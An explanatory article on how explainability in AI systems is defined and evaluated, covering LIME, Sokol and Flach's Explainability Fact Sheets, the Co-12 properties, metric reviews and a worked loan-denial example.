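# Measuring Explainability in AI Systems

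## What is being measured when an AI system is called explainable?

Explainability is the degree to which people can gain a correct and usable understanding of an AI system. Most researchers use the term interchangeably with "interpretability". Most of today's AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function with internal numbers called parameters. A computer adjusts these parameters until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples. The resulting model follows rules that nobody wrote down and that can't simply be read from its millions or billions of parameters. This makes explainability important when a bank turns down borrowers because of a model's score, or when a doctor has to decide whether to believe a model's diagnosis.

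Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to help people understand AI models. It has produced hundreds of methods for explaining models, but much less agreement on how to tell whether a method has worked.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton's reading of the literature suggested that the term had no settled meaning, so these claims only sounded scientific. For example, linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are commonly said to be more interpretable than deep neural networks. This is true if "interpretable" means that mathematicians can prove how training will turn out, but not if it means that a person can grasp the whole model at once, because nobody can do that with a linear model that has thousands of inputs either. Lipton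 recommended that anyone who calls a model interpretable define the term and show evidence that the model fits the definition.

Few papers have adopted this remedy. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

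Tests with people are also scarce, though estimates vary. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their papers. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in five included a user study, and a third offered only a few convincing examples. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found such tests in 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%). Their figure is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for "user study", a very common name for such a test.

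### A loan denial

A small example makes it easier to see what a definition would have to settle. Imagine a lender whose model takes three facts about an applicant, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if not: a missed payment (*a*), high debt (*b*) and low income (*c*). The model's output is a denial score:

score = max(0.1, 0.5*a*, 0.9*bc*)

The score is the largest of the three numbers in the brackets, so every applicant scores at least 0.1. The lender denies the loan when the score is above 0.6. A missed payment alone raises the score to 0.5, which is not enough for a denial. High debt or low income alone does not raise the score, but an applicant with both scores 0.9. The applicant in this example has a missed payment, high debt and low income, so the score is 0.9 and the lender denies the loan.

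Real lenders in the United States have to explain such decisions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the rule, which dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A creditor who turns someone down must state the "principal reasons", and under the official interpretation these must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered. The rule does not prescribe how to select the reasons.

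### Four objects of measurement

If the lender advertises its system as explainable, it could mean that anyone can calculate an applicant's score by hand, which Lipton calls simulatability, and that each symbol in the formula stands for something a borrower would recognise, which he calls decomposability. Both are properties of the model, so they hold whether or not the applicant ever receives a notice.

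The lender could instead be talking about the notice. In that case, the question is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately represents the model's behaviour or the process behind it. A notice that gave the applicant's age as the reason would be wrong, however convincing, because age is not one of the model's inputs. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and Nauta and colleagues warn against mistaking it for accuracy. An explanation that looks odd may also be accurate, if the model has picked up something odd from its data.

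An applicant may not understand a notice even if it is accurate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, distinguish correctness, which is a property of the explanation, from understanding, which is a state of the user. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts, using highlights meant to show which regions the classification was based on. Even among participants whose highlights were entirely correct, only some did much better than guessing. Asking people whether they understand is not enough either. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), users rated their own understanding lower after a test of their mental model, meaning their idea of what the system does and how.

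The lender's management may instead care whether loan officers make better decisions with the explanation than with the score alone. This tests the person and the system working together. In the evaluation framework of *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) choose what to score based on how explanations are used. They score the repaired model if an engineer uses explanations to repair it, the student if a student uses them to learn, and the pair if a person and an AI share a task.

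Success with one of these objects does not guarantee success with another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. The predictions were the same in every case, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at following it when that would have helped them. In most of the experiments, people who saw a formula were also worse at noticing when the model had badly overpriced an unusual apartment. The likely reason is information overload, because the gap nearly disappeared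 when a note on the screen pointed out the unusual apartments. The participants were lay people, not estate agents, but the lender's staff might similarly understand its model very well without making better lending decisions.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, such as one applicant's denial. A global explanation describes how the model behaves as a whole, such as which facts tend to lead to denials across all applicants. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that people need local explanations when they want a particular decision justified, and global ones when they are looking for bias or trying to learn something scientific from the model.

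Explanations also differ in origin. The loan formula is what Nauta and colleagues call intrinsically interpretable, meaning that the model is its own explanation. Few large models are like this. For the rest, people depend on post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces once the model is finished or has given its answer. Lipton noted that a post-hoc explanation can be useful without showing how the model works inside, and that people's accounts of their own decisions are probably of this kind. He also warned that developers who tune explanations until users are happy may end up with ones that are plausible but misleading.

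Most of the local explanations that researchers test take one of a few forms. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on the output, so for the denied applicant it would give one number each for the missed payment, the debt and the income. A rationale names a subset of the inputs as the reason, without numbers, for example "high debt and low income". American denial notices take this form because creditors must name the factors but need not describe how or why they counted against the applicant. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, people often produce rationales by keeping only the inputs with the highest numbers in an attribution. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the outcome. If the applicant's debt had not been high, the score would have been 0.5 and the lender would have granted the loan. This one denial can be explained in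 many different ways, and the explanations' ratings will depend on the measure used.

Among the best-known sources of feature attributions is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME treats the model as a sealed box. It starts from the input in question, say a short text, and makes many altered copies by deleting words at random. It runs the model on each copy and records the output, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Then it fits a small linear model to those outputs, with a cap on the number of words it may use, and the weights of that small model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

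Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

Here *f* is the original model, *z* runs over the altered copies, and π(*z*) is larger the closer a copy is to the original.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on posts held back from training. LIME showed that for one post the classifier had relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion but happened to be common in one of the two groups. But Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's output is not approximately linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. The loan formula is a simple example, since debt matters only in combination with income. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting procedure also has several sources of uncertainty.

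### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted the ways of testing explanations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how realistic their task is. Many later researchers have adopted the scheme. Under it, the test should match the claim, so someone who claims that explanations improve medical diagnoses has to show that doctors make better diagnoses with them.

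Functionally-grounded evaluation, the level that needs the fewest resources, takes a little computing time and requires no participants or ethics approval. A researcher picks a quantity that a computer can calculate and uses it as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. For counterfactual explanations, a common choice is the number of inputs that have to change, where fewer is better. It is hard to know whether a proxy is any good, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended such measures mainly where experiments with people had already validated them. For example, Kenny and colleagues note that counterfactuals with the fewest changes often fail to suggest anything a person could act on.

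Human-grounded evaluation tests real people, usually lay people, on a simplified task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) recruited 200 online workers and showed them 24 pictures of meals. For each meal, the workers read an explanation from a simulated AI and predicted whether the AI would judge the fat content to be above a certain percentage. The task took seven minutes on average and paid $2, so wages for the whole experiment came to about $400. Such a short, low-cost task lets researchers use large samples and tightly control what each participant sees.

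Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the findings carry over to real use. In a second, more realistic online experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice and explanation available. Workers in the simplified task, who predicted what the AI would decide, had preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals. The participants who made their own decisions instead preferred explanations that listed the ingredients, even though they caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals. Nauta and colleagues cite several critics who raise a further objection to relying on people's judgments, which is that participants tend to reward explanations that are simple and match their expectations, whatever the model is really doing.

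The top level is application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users do the real task. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with three professional fraud analysts and a large online merchant. The analysts approved, declined or escalated past purchases that the merchant's model was unsure about. The seven conditions, with 500 purchases each, were the purchase data alone, the data with the model's risk score, and the data and score with one of five kinds of explanation. Three kinds came from LIME and two similar attribution methods, and the other two consisted of random or irrelevant features.

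The score alone cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds. The three genuine explanation methods raised it again to between 58 and 67 seconds and did not significantly reduce the money lost to wrong decisions. Random explanations did about as well on that measure. The analysts still reported more confidence in their decisions with the genuine explanations than with the score alone.

Evidence of this sort is hard to get. The study needed a willing company, its live fraud model and some 3,500 expert reviews, yet it rests on three people, who went through the explanation conditions one after another and may have learned to ignore what they were shown. Realistic experiments can also produce conflicting results. An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), found that explanations improved accuracy compared with the score alone. In that experiment,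 half of the purchases were fraudulent, against a true rate of 15%, and every mistake counted the same. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the true rate and weighted each mistake by the money at stake, and they think choices like these may account for the different result.

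## What does an Explainability Fact Sheet record?

Experiments like Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud study show how a few explanation methods worked for one team with one model. Anyone choosing a method also needs more basic facts, such as whether it works with their kind of model, how long each explanation takes to compute, and whether running it again would give the same explanation. In 2020 these facts were scattered across many papers, and researchers did not always disclose their methods' limitations. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) proposed that every explanation method come with a document covering the same 36 points.

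Sokol and Flach compiled the list by surveying research on explainable AI. Some papers proposed criteria for explanations directly, from the perspective of computer science or the social sciences. Others introduced new methods, and from these Sokol and Flach extracted the criteria that the researchers had used to design and test their work. They tried to include every criterion, merging only similar ones that had different names. The list is a good guide to what researchers had wanted from explanations by 2020, but the survey did not test which of these properties help people.

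Sokol and Flach also worried that methods lose some of their good properties when they are implemented in software. A counterfactual explanation could in principle be a conversation in which a rejected applicant asks about one change after another, but a program may print only one counterfactual. A sheet should therefore make clear whether each part describes the theory, a particular program or both.

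The list has three uses. Once filled in for a method, it is a fact sheet that helps others assess the method and compare it with alternatives. People designing a new method can use the blank list as a work sheet. It can also be a checklist, which Sokol's course slides, *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, suggest to policymakers and auditors for inspection and certification. Sokol and Flach had in mind the checklists that surgical teams use to account for every tool after an operation, since even experienced people make obvious mistakes under stress or when a task is repetitive.

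### The five dimensions

The 36 entries fall into five groups, which Sokol and Flach call dimensions.

| Dimension | Subject | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Functional (F1–F9) | Where the method works | learning type, problem type, target, scope, computing cost, suitable models, relation to the model, suitable inputs, caveats and assumptions |
| Operational (O1–O10) | How people use it | explanation family, medium, interaction, domain, transparency of data and model, audience, function, causality versus actionability, trust versus performance, provenance |
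| Usability (U1–U11) | How good the explanations are for the person receiving them | soundness, completeness, context, interactiveness, actionability, chronology, coherence, novelty, complexity, personalisation, parsimony |
| Safety (S1–S4) | Privacy, security and robustness | information leakage, misuse, invariance, explanation quality |
| Validation (V1–V2) | Evidence that it works | user studies, synthetic experiments |

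The functional entries help an engineer rule out unsuitable methods, and most have a definite answer. They record whether a method explains data, whole models or single predictions (F3), and whether its scope is local, global or in between, such as one subgroup of customers (F4). They also record whether it works with any model, one family of models or a single type (F6). A sheet can give the amount of computation required (F5) as a formula or a measurement, such as the average time per explanation over 1,000 runs on a stated computer. Anything else goes under caveats (F9), for example that nobody has tested the method on long texts, or that it assumes the inputs are independent.

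The operational entries describe the setting in which people will use the explanations. They include whether the explanation is a chart or a sentence (O2) and whether the audience needs expert knowledge (O6). Causality versus actionability (O8) is meant to prevent a common misreading. A notice may correctly tell an applicant that less debt would have changed the model's output, but this does not show that debt causes people to miss payments. Provenance (O10) covers whether an explanation comes from the model, data or both.

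Sokol's slides show how an engineer at a music service might read these two groups. The service has to explain song recommendations in real time, so the engineer checks how much computation the explanations need to see whether they would cause a lag. Its listeners know about genre and pace but nothing about machine learning, which narrows the choice of audience and medium.

### Soundness, completeness and the reader's needs

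Several of the usability entries correspond to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which require speakers to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say no more than necessary. Soundness (U1) corresponds to truthfulness. It measures how well an explanation agrees with the model, so it is close to what most researchers call faithfulness. Sokol and Flach suggest comparing the outputs of the original model with those of the simpler model that serves as the explanation. The entry does not apply when the model is its own explanation, because there is nothing to compare.

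The lender's formula from the earlier example shows what such a comparison can miss. There are eight possible applicants, since each of the three facts is either true or false. If an analyst counts all eight equally and fits a weighted sum to their scores, the best fit is:

0.3*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.3*c*

For the applicant with a missed payment, high debt and low income, this gives 0.9, exactly the model's score, and the average squared error over all eight applicants is only 0.03. But an explanation can match an output perfectly and still misstate the reasons for it. The sum gives the missed payment a third of the credit, although this applicant would have scored 0.9 without it. It also gives 0.6 to someone with high debt and low income but no missed payment. That score would get the person a loan, but the real model gives them 0.9 and denies it. LIME's numbers would differ, but it also has to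 describe the model with a weighted sum.

By completeness (U2), Sokol and Flach mean that an explanation holds beyond the case it was produced for, not that it leaves nothing out. One measure is the share of cases to which the explanation applies. The rationale "high debt and low income" covers two of the eight possible applicants, or 25%. Adding "missed payment" would reduce this to one in eight. If an explanation applies to only some cases, the context entry (U3) should include a warning, such as "It only holds for people older than 25."

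Parsimony (U11) requires an explanation to fill the most gaps in a person's knowledge with the fewest arguments. For a counterfactual, that means changing as few facts as possible. Actionability (U5) favours changes that people can make, such as paying back a loan, over changes they can't, such as being younger. Chronology (U6) favours recent causes. If an applicant has three loans and would qualify with any two of them, it feels more natural to blame the latest.

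Coherence (U7) means that an explanation fits what the person already believes. People are more likely to accept such an explanation, and Sokol and Flach note that people tend to ignore information that contradicts their beliefs. Maximising coherence is therefore risky, because accurate explanations sometimes look odd. Coherence also conflicts with novelty (U8), the requirement that an explanation contain surprising information. Coherence, novelty, complexity (U9) and personalisation (U10) all depend on what a particular user knows. Sokol and Flach consider personalisation the hardest entry to satisfy.

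### Safety and validation

Information leakage (S1) covers what an explanation reveals about the model or its training data. A lender that tells someone "Had you been older than 30, your loan application would have been approved" reveals an exact threshold. Sokol and Flach suggest vaguer wording, such as "slightly more", or shorter explanations. Misuse (S2) covers what people might do with the leaked information, such as copying the model or rounding up their income on the next application.

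Invariance (S3) has two parts. A method is stable if it gives the same explanation for the same inputs, which anyone can check by running it repeatedly. It is consistent if similar cases get similar explanations, and if explanations of the same case remain comparable when the model changes. Sokol and Flach include the last condition because explanations should ideally reveal something about the world rather than a quirk of one model. This condition is in tension with soundness. If one lender's model rejects an applicant for a missed payment and another's rejects the same person for high debt, sound explanations of the two decisions have to differ.

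Explanation quality (S4) covers only whether a method accounts for the model's confidence and for how common similar cases were in the training data. When a prediction is little better than a guess, people learn little about the world from even a sound explanation of it. Sokol and Flach recommend listing the sources of uncertainty next to each explanation.

The validation entries record any tests with people (V1) and any without them (V2). Sokol and Flach warn that studies with people can mislead in several ways. Participants may overestimate how well they understand something, or fail to notice a change in an image unless someone highlights it. They may also pick a "best" explanation only because the researchers made them choose, so Sokol and Flach advise letting participants reject all the options.

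### The sheet for LIME

Sokol and Flach published a completed sheet for LIME, which explains one output by fitting a small linear model to altered copies of the input. They classify it as local, post-hoc and model-agnostic, meaning it works with any model. The official program is slightly less flexible because it can only explain classifiers that output probabilities. The entry on computation gives no timings but lists the demanding steps. LIME has to run the original model on every altered copy, measure how far each copy is from the original input, and train a separate small model for each class it explains.

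For soundness, the sheet recommends three error measurements:

- the error around the input in question, which shows whether the small model is any good where people will use it;
- the error around the nearest decision boundary, the place where the original model's answer changes;
- the error over a whole data set, such as the training data.

All three compare the small model's outputs with the original model's, using the average squared difference or a similar measure. Sokol and Flach give no values for them, and no general values exist because the errors depend on the model and data that LIME is explaining.

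The fact sheet for LIME lists its explanations as "not complete", because they apply only to the sentence, image or table row for which LIME produced them. The context entry is "not applicable" for the same reason, which is strange, because that entry is partly meant to make the limits of a local explanation explicit. LIME also takes no account of chronology, coherence or novelty, and users can't personalise its explanations. It does better on parsimony, because it can limit the number of inputs or words it shows.

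Under invariance, Sokol and Flach warn that LIME may be unstable. It fits its small model to a random sample of altered copies, so another run can produce different weights. With images, dividing the picture into regions can add further randomness. With tables, the official program sorts numbers into ranges, such as ages 15 to 18, and creates altered copies by switching between ranges. The original model needs actual numbers, so the program picks a random value from each range. Users can make the results repeatable by fixing the starting point of the random number generator, but the answer may still depend on an arbitrary sample. A large enough sample might solve the problem, but according to the sheet, LIME comes with no guidance on how large is enough.

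The validation entries list three user studies and three simulated ones, all from the original LIME paper. In the user studies, people used explanations to choose the better of two classifiers, improve a classifier by changing its inputs, and spot irregularities in a classifier's behaviour. The simulations tested whether LIME identified the inputs that mattered most to a model simple enough to check, whether its explanations revealed inputs that a user should not trust, and whether they helped identify the better of two models.

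Suppose the lender is thinking of using LIME to write its denial notices. It would learn from the sheet that LIME works with its existing model, does not reduce the model's accuracy, and requires no knowledge of machine learning from applicants, provided they understand the inputs. It would also learn that LIME doesn't show applicants how much they would have to change, and that an applicant who asked twice might get different reasons each time. The second problem is serious for an American lender, which has a legal duty to state its reasons accurately. The lender would still have to measure soundness on its own model. It would also need to run a study with applicants, since all six listed experiments concern people choosing, trusting or repairing models.

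### Does LIME leak information?

Sokol and Flach state in the sheet that LIME's explanations "do not leak any information", because they consist only of the small model's weights. Their one exception is that sorting a table's numbers into ranges may reveal something about the data, such as its quartiles. Their claim is stronger than their own description of the entry supports, since they note there that local post-hoc explanations can leak a model's behaviour around the chosen input.

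Researchers often measure leakage with a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. A successful attack on the lender could reveal that someone had once borrowed from it. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, ran such attacks on feature attributions. They reasoned that a model's predictions tend to be more confident on records it was trained on, so small changes to those records affect its output less and the numbers in the attribution vary less. The attacks worked on attributions calculated directly from a model's gradients (how fast its output changes with each input) when the data were purchase records or hospital stays, but failed on images and on data with few inputs.

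Shokri and colleagues also attacked two methods that rely on altered copies of the input. The attacks did no better than guessing against SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies. They tested the other method, LIME, on a smaller scale because each explanation took a few seconds to compute. *SoK* (2023), a review of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, reports that the attacks were less effective against both methods than against the gradient-based ones. Shokri and colleagues suspect that this is because the altered copies don't look like real data, which may also make the explanations less faithful.

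More recently, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tested whether an attack could identify an image classifier's training images using only LIME explanations. When set to flag 0.1% of the images outside the training data, the attack caught 0.37% of those in it, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This suggests a small leak, though the same attack scored below chance on SmoothGrad (0.07%), so some of the difference may be noise. Ben Hmida and colleagues considered this attack weak and built a stronger one, which found up to 74.9% more leakage from explanation methods than earlier research had reported. They trained the stronger attack on images from two sources, one for images in the classifier's training data and another for images outside it, so it may partly have learned to tell the sources apart.

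On this evidence, LIME probably leaks little information compared with gradient-based methods, but "do not leak any information" is too strong. A catch rate like Ben Hmida and colleagues' would be a better entry than a sentence of reasoning, as long as the sheet also described the attack.

### Prose, self-reporting and conflicts

Much of a completed sheet consists of judgements written in prose. Sokol and Flach accept this, and divide the entries into quantitative ones, which people can measure or settle, and qualitative ones, which call for an argument or a user study. Engineers sometimes set a stricter standard. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a guideline for writing explainability requirements, counts a requirement as verifiable only if objective criteria or tests can show whether a system satisfies it. It also says each requirement should describe exactly one thing. The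 sheet's context entry would break this second rule because it covers the conditions under which an explanation holds, its oddities, its similarity to other cases and the importance of each reason.

Sokol and Flach reply that the lack of a "correct" answer should not count against the sheets, because discussing a property that nobody can measure still informs readers. They chose the name "fact sheet" over "standard" or "guideline" so that people could fill in as much or as little as they liked. They feared that an enforced standard would slow research, and left standard-setting to bodies such as the engineering association IEEE. This is a reasonable defence of using a sheet to describe one method, but a weaker defence of using sheets to compare methods, since two authors may interpret the same entry differently or leave it blank.

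Sokol's own examples show how easily that happens. According to the 2020 paper, ordinary counterfactuals put completeness before soundness because they apply to only one case. This looks like a slip, since an explanation that applies to only one case is incomplete, and Sokol's slides mark counterfactuals as sound but not complete. The slides also give counterfactuals a tick for actionability, but their example is "Had you been 10 years younger, your loan application would be accepted." The tick presumably means that users can ask for a change they are able to make, but a reader could easily think it means that every explanation is actionable.

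Self-reporting is another weakness. Sokol and Flach think a method's designers and programmers are best placed to fill in its sheet, but these people also have the most to gain from flattering answers. Outsiders can make mistakes too. Sokol and Flach, who did not invent LIME, wrote in its sheet that nobody had studied the consistency of its explanations. The paper published with the sheet cites studies that had found those explanations unstable, including *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* Sokol and Flach proposed letting other researchers review and correct the sheets, which would probably have caught this mistake.

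The sheets also don't weight their entries, so readers have to decide what to do when entries conflict. Soundness often conflicts with simplicity, because a short explanation of a complicated model has to leave something out. Methods that work with any model can't use what is known about a particular one, which makes it harder for them to be both sound and complete. Sokol and Flach cite experiments by Kulesza and colleagues that favour completeness when designers have to choose, but also work by Eiband and colleagues suggesting that the right choice depends on the application. The research review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes a further conflict with privacy, because methods with better explanations can also leak more private information.

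Fixed weights would probably not help much, since a hospital and a music service have good reasons to rank these properties differently. In the slides, Sokol advises choosing between conflicting properties and justifying the choice. A buyer can at least use a sheet to see which choices a method's designers made.

### What became of the sheets

Sokol and Flach planned a public website, perhaps hosted on GitHub, where anyone could submit a sheet and the whole field could help keep it up to date. They said they were working on sheets for other popular methods, starting with counterfactual explanations. As of December 2026, the website does not seem to have appeared, and the LIME sheet seems to be the only completed one that is public. It is also the only one in Sokol's later teaching slides. Sokol and Flach had warned that an exhaustive sheet takes a lot of time and work, and no one is required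 to write one.

Other organisations now publish shorter entries that record some of the same information. The Alan Turing Institute's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, a page in an online catalogue, lists unstable explanations and a poor fit to highly non-linear models among LIME's limitations. LIME also has an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Neither follows the 36-entry template.

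The list has lasted better as a taxonomy, a scheme for classifying explanation methods. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers that present or discuss such schemes. He groups Sokol and Flach's taxonomy with those that describe methods along many separate dimensions, an approach he thinks is probably best for people who want an overview of the field. He doubts that any single practical taxonomy can cover the whole field. Among other remedies, he suggests a database of explanation methods, much like the website Sokol and Flach had planned.

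Sokol has kept working on the gap between methods and their software. For one short project in xmlx-io's *Machine Learning Explainability*, a course he taught, students set out a method's assumptions and how its most popular implementation departs from them. With Flach and others, he produced *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (2022), training materials for building explanation tools from interchangeable parts. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), he and Julia Vogt argue for validating those parts as well as the finished tool. In 2025, Sokol and Flach published LIMEtree, a method related to LIME that explains several classes together, whereas LIME needs a separate small model for each.

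Sokol and Flach's Explainability Fact Sheets describe methods for explaining an AI system's decisions. They are easy to confuse with two similar documents from 2019 that describe the system itself. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced, describe a trained model, and the FactSheets that Arnold and colleagues proposed at IBM describe an AI service, including its capabilities, constraints and biases. Companies usually treat the workings of their AI services as trade secrets, so an outsider would struggle to complete an IBM FactSheet, but anyone who knows an explanation method or its code can complete an Explainability Fact Sheet for it.

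None of the 36 entries defines explainability. In another set of slides, *Introduction to Machine Learning Explainability*, Sokol tells students that the taxonomy "does not define explainability". The slides then give a definition from *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), his follow-up paper with Flach. The definition has three parts: insight into how a system operates, the background knowledge a person brings to it, and the reasoning that person does with both. In the slides, explainability means the person "walking away with understanding". By that definition, even a method with an excellent sheet could fail to explain a system to a particular user.

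## Which qualities should a good explanation have?

Sokol and Flach's fact sheets mix the qualities of explanations with practical details about the method that produces them, such as which models it works with. Nauta and colleagues tried to list the qualities alone. They collected the criteria proposed in earlier papers, merged those that overlapped and ended up with twelve, which they call the Co-12 properties because every name begins with "Co". They recommend measuring how far an explanation has each property, rather than treating systems as simply explainable or not.

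| Property | Question | One way to check it without users |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation true to the model? | Remove an input and see whether the output changes as much as the explanation implies |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it describe? | Give the model only the inputs that the explanation names and see whether the output stays the same |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Compare the explanations of two models that always give the same outputs |
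| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Change an input slightly and compare the two explanations |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why this outcome occurred and not another? | Check that explanations for different outcomes differ |
| Covariate complexity | Do the features in it, and the ways they combine, make sense to people? | Check whether each feature matches a concept that people have labelled |
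| Compactness | How long is it? | Count the features or rules |
| Composition | How is it organised and presented? | If it includes generated images, measure how closely they resemble real ones |
| Confidence | Does it give accurate information about certainty? | Check whether the stated uncertainty tracks the model's accuracy |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | Estimate how hard it would be for the user to act on it |
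| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know and believe? | Compare it with an explanation that people have supplied |
| Controllability | Can the user correct it or interact with it? | Measure how much it improves after feedback |

The first six properties concern the content of an explanation, the next three its presentation, and the last three its user.

Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 58% reported some kind of measurement, but most of these covered only one or two of the twelve properties. Less than a quarter of the user studies, and only about one in twenty of all the papers, tested explanations on experts in the relevant field.

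Researchers who measured only one property often chose coherence, which is risky because coherence is a form of plausibility. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by looking for snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow would score badly when compared with an outline of the animal, even though it correctly shows how the flawed classifier works.

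### Where metrics are missing

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, January 2026) is a larger review, which examined 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed an original metric or a new variant of one. VXAI is its abbreviation for the evaluation of explainable AI. The review covered only metrics that a computer can calculate without human participants, and sorted more than 400 of them into 41 groups.

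Each group has a place in three classifications. The first is the quality that the metrics measure, for which Dembinsky and colleagues use seven headings:

- parsimony, which means keeping explanations short;
- plausibility;
- coverage, which means that every case gets an explanation;
- fidelity, which means reflecting the model's true reasoning;
- continuity;
- consistency;
- efficiency, which includes computing time.

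They left out controllability and composition because they saw no way to calculate them without users.

The second classification is by type of explanation, such as feature attributions or text. The third is by how much the metric interferes with the model or its data. Some metrics use only the explanation, while others also use the model's outputs, alter its inputs, or alter the model itself, for instance by retraining it. The most demanding metrics require an experiment in which the right explanation is known in advance. A lender could easily count the reasons in a denial notice. By retraining the model, it could learn something about the explanation method, but little about whether a particular notice was good.

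Of the 41 groups, 18 measure fidelity, 12 measure plausibility, two measure coverage, two measure consistency, and one measures efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues don't see the low counts for the last three as much of a problem, since these qualities are fairly easy to measure and one good metric can be worth more than several weak ones.

The shortage is more serious for some types of explanation. Twenty-five groups of metrics apply to feature attributions, but researchers have used only six with explanations based on concepts and only two with explanations in ordinary language. Dembinsky and colleagues think another fifteen could be adapted to ordinary language, but they found no published examples. Language models usually give explanations in words, so the explanations most people now see have the fewest metrics.

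Although there are many metrics, few come with a threshold for a good score, so Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing explanations with random ones. The most popular group of metrics, with 119 sources, compares explanations with a known right answer. That answer is often what human annotators would have based the decision on. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, there is no reason to assume that the model reasons as the annotators do, so these comparisons often measure plausibility instead of fidelity.

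### One word with several meanings

Across 160 publications, Speith found nearly 250 properties that researchers propose for evaluating explanation methods. Many of the terms are synonyms or overlap, so the number of distinct ideas must be much smaller. Speith presented these preliminary results at a 2025 seminar, and Stumpf, Teso and Daly summarize them in the seminar's report in *Explainability in Focus*.

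"Completeness" can be a confusing term because researchers define it differently. Sokol and Flach call an explanation complete if it generalises to other cases. Nauta and colleagues use the word for how much of the model an explanation describes. They divide it into reasoning-completeness, which concerns the model's internal workings, and output-completeness, which concerns whether the explanation is enough to account for the output.

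In the loan example, where the score is max(0.1, 0.5*a*, 0.9*bc*), the rationale "high debt and low income" was only 25% complete by Sokol and Flach's measure.

Nauta and colleagues describe two tests of output-completeness. For the applicant with all three problems, a rationale consisting of high debt and low income passes both. If the model receives only those two facts, the score is still 0.9 and the lender still denies the loan. Without them, the score falls to 0.5 and the lender grants it. A buyer comparing two products could therefore find the same explanation listed as "25% complete" in one and "fully output-complete" in the other, and both labels would be correct.

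Researchers also disagree about what some tests measure. When a simple model is used to explain another model, an analyst can check how often the two give the same output. Sokol and Flach call this agreement soundness. Nauta and colleagues call it output-completeness and distinguish it from correctness, because two models can agree on every output for different reasons. Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness into fidelity, arguing that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it includes irrelevant features or leaves out important ones.

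Speith recommends paying more attention to what a study measures, for example whether it tests people's understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. It would also help if researchers reported how they calculate a property, as well as its name.

### The official lists

Standards bodies have drawn up lists of their own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2021), proposed four principles for explainable AI systems:

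- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes.
- **Meaningful:** individual users can understand the explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect how the system produced its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

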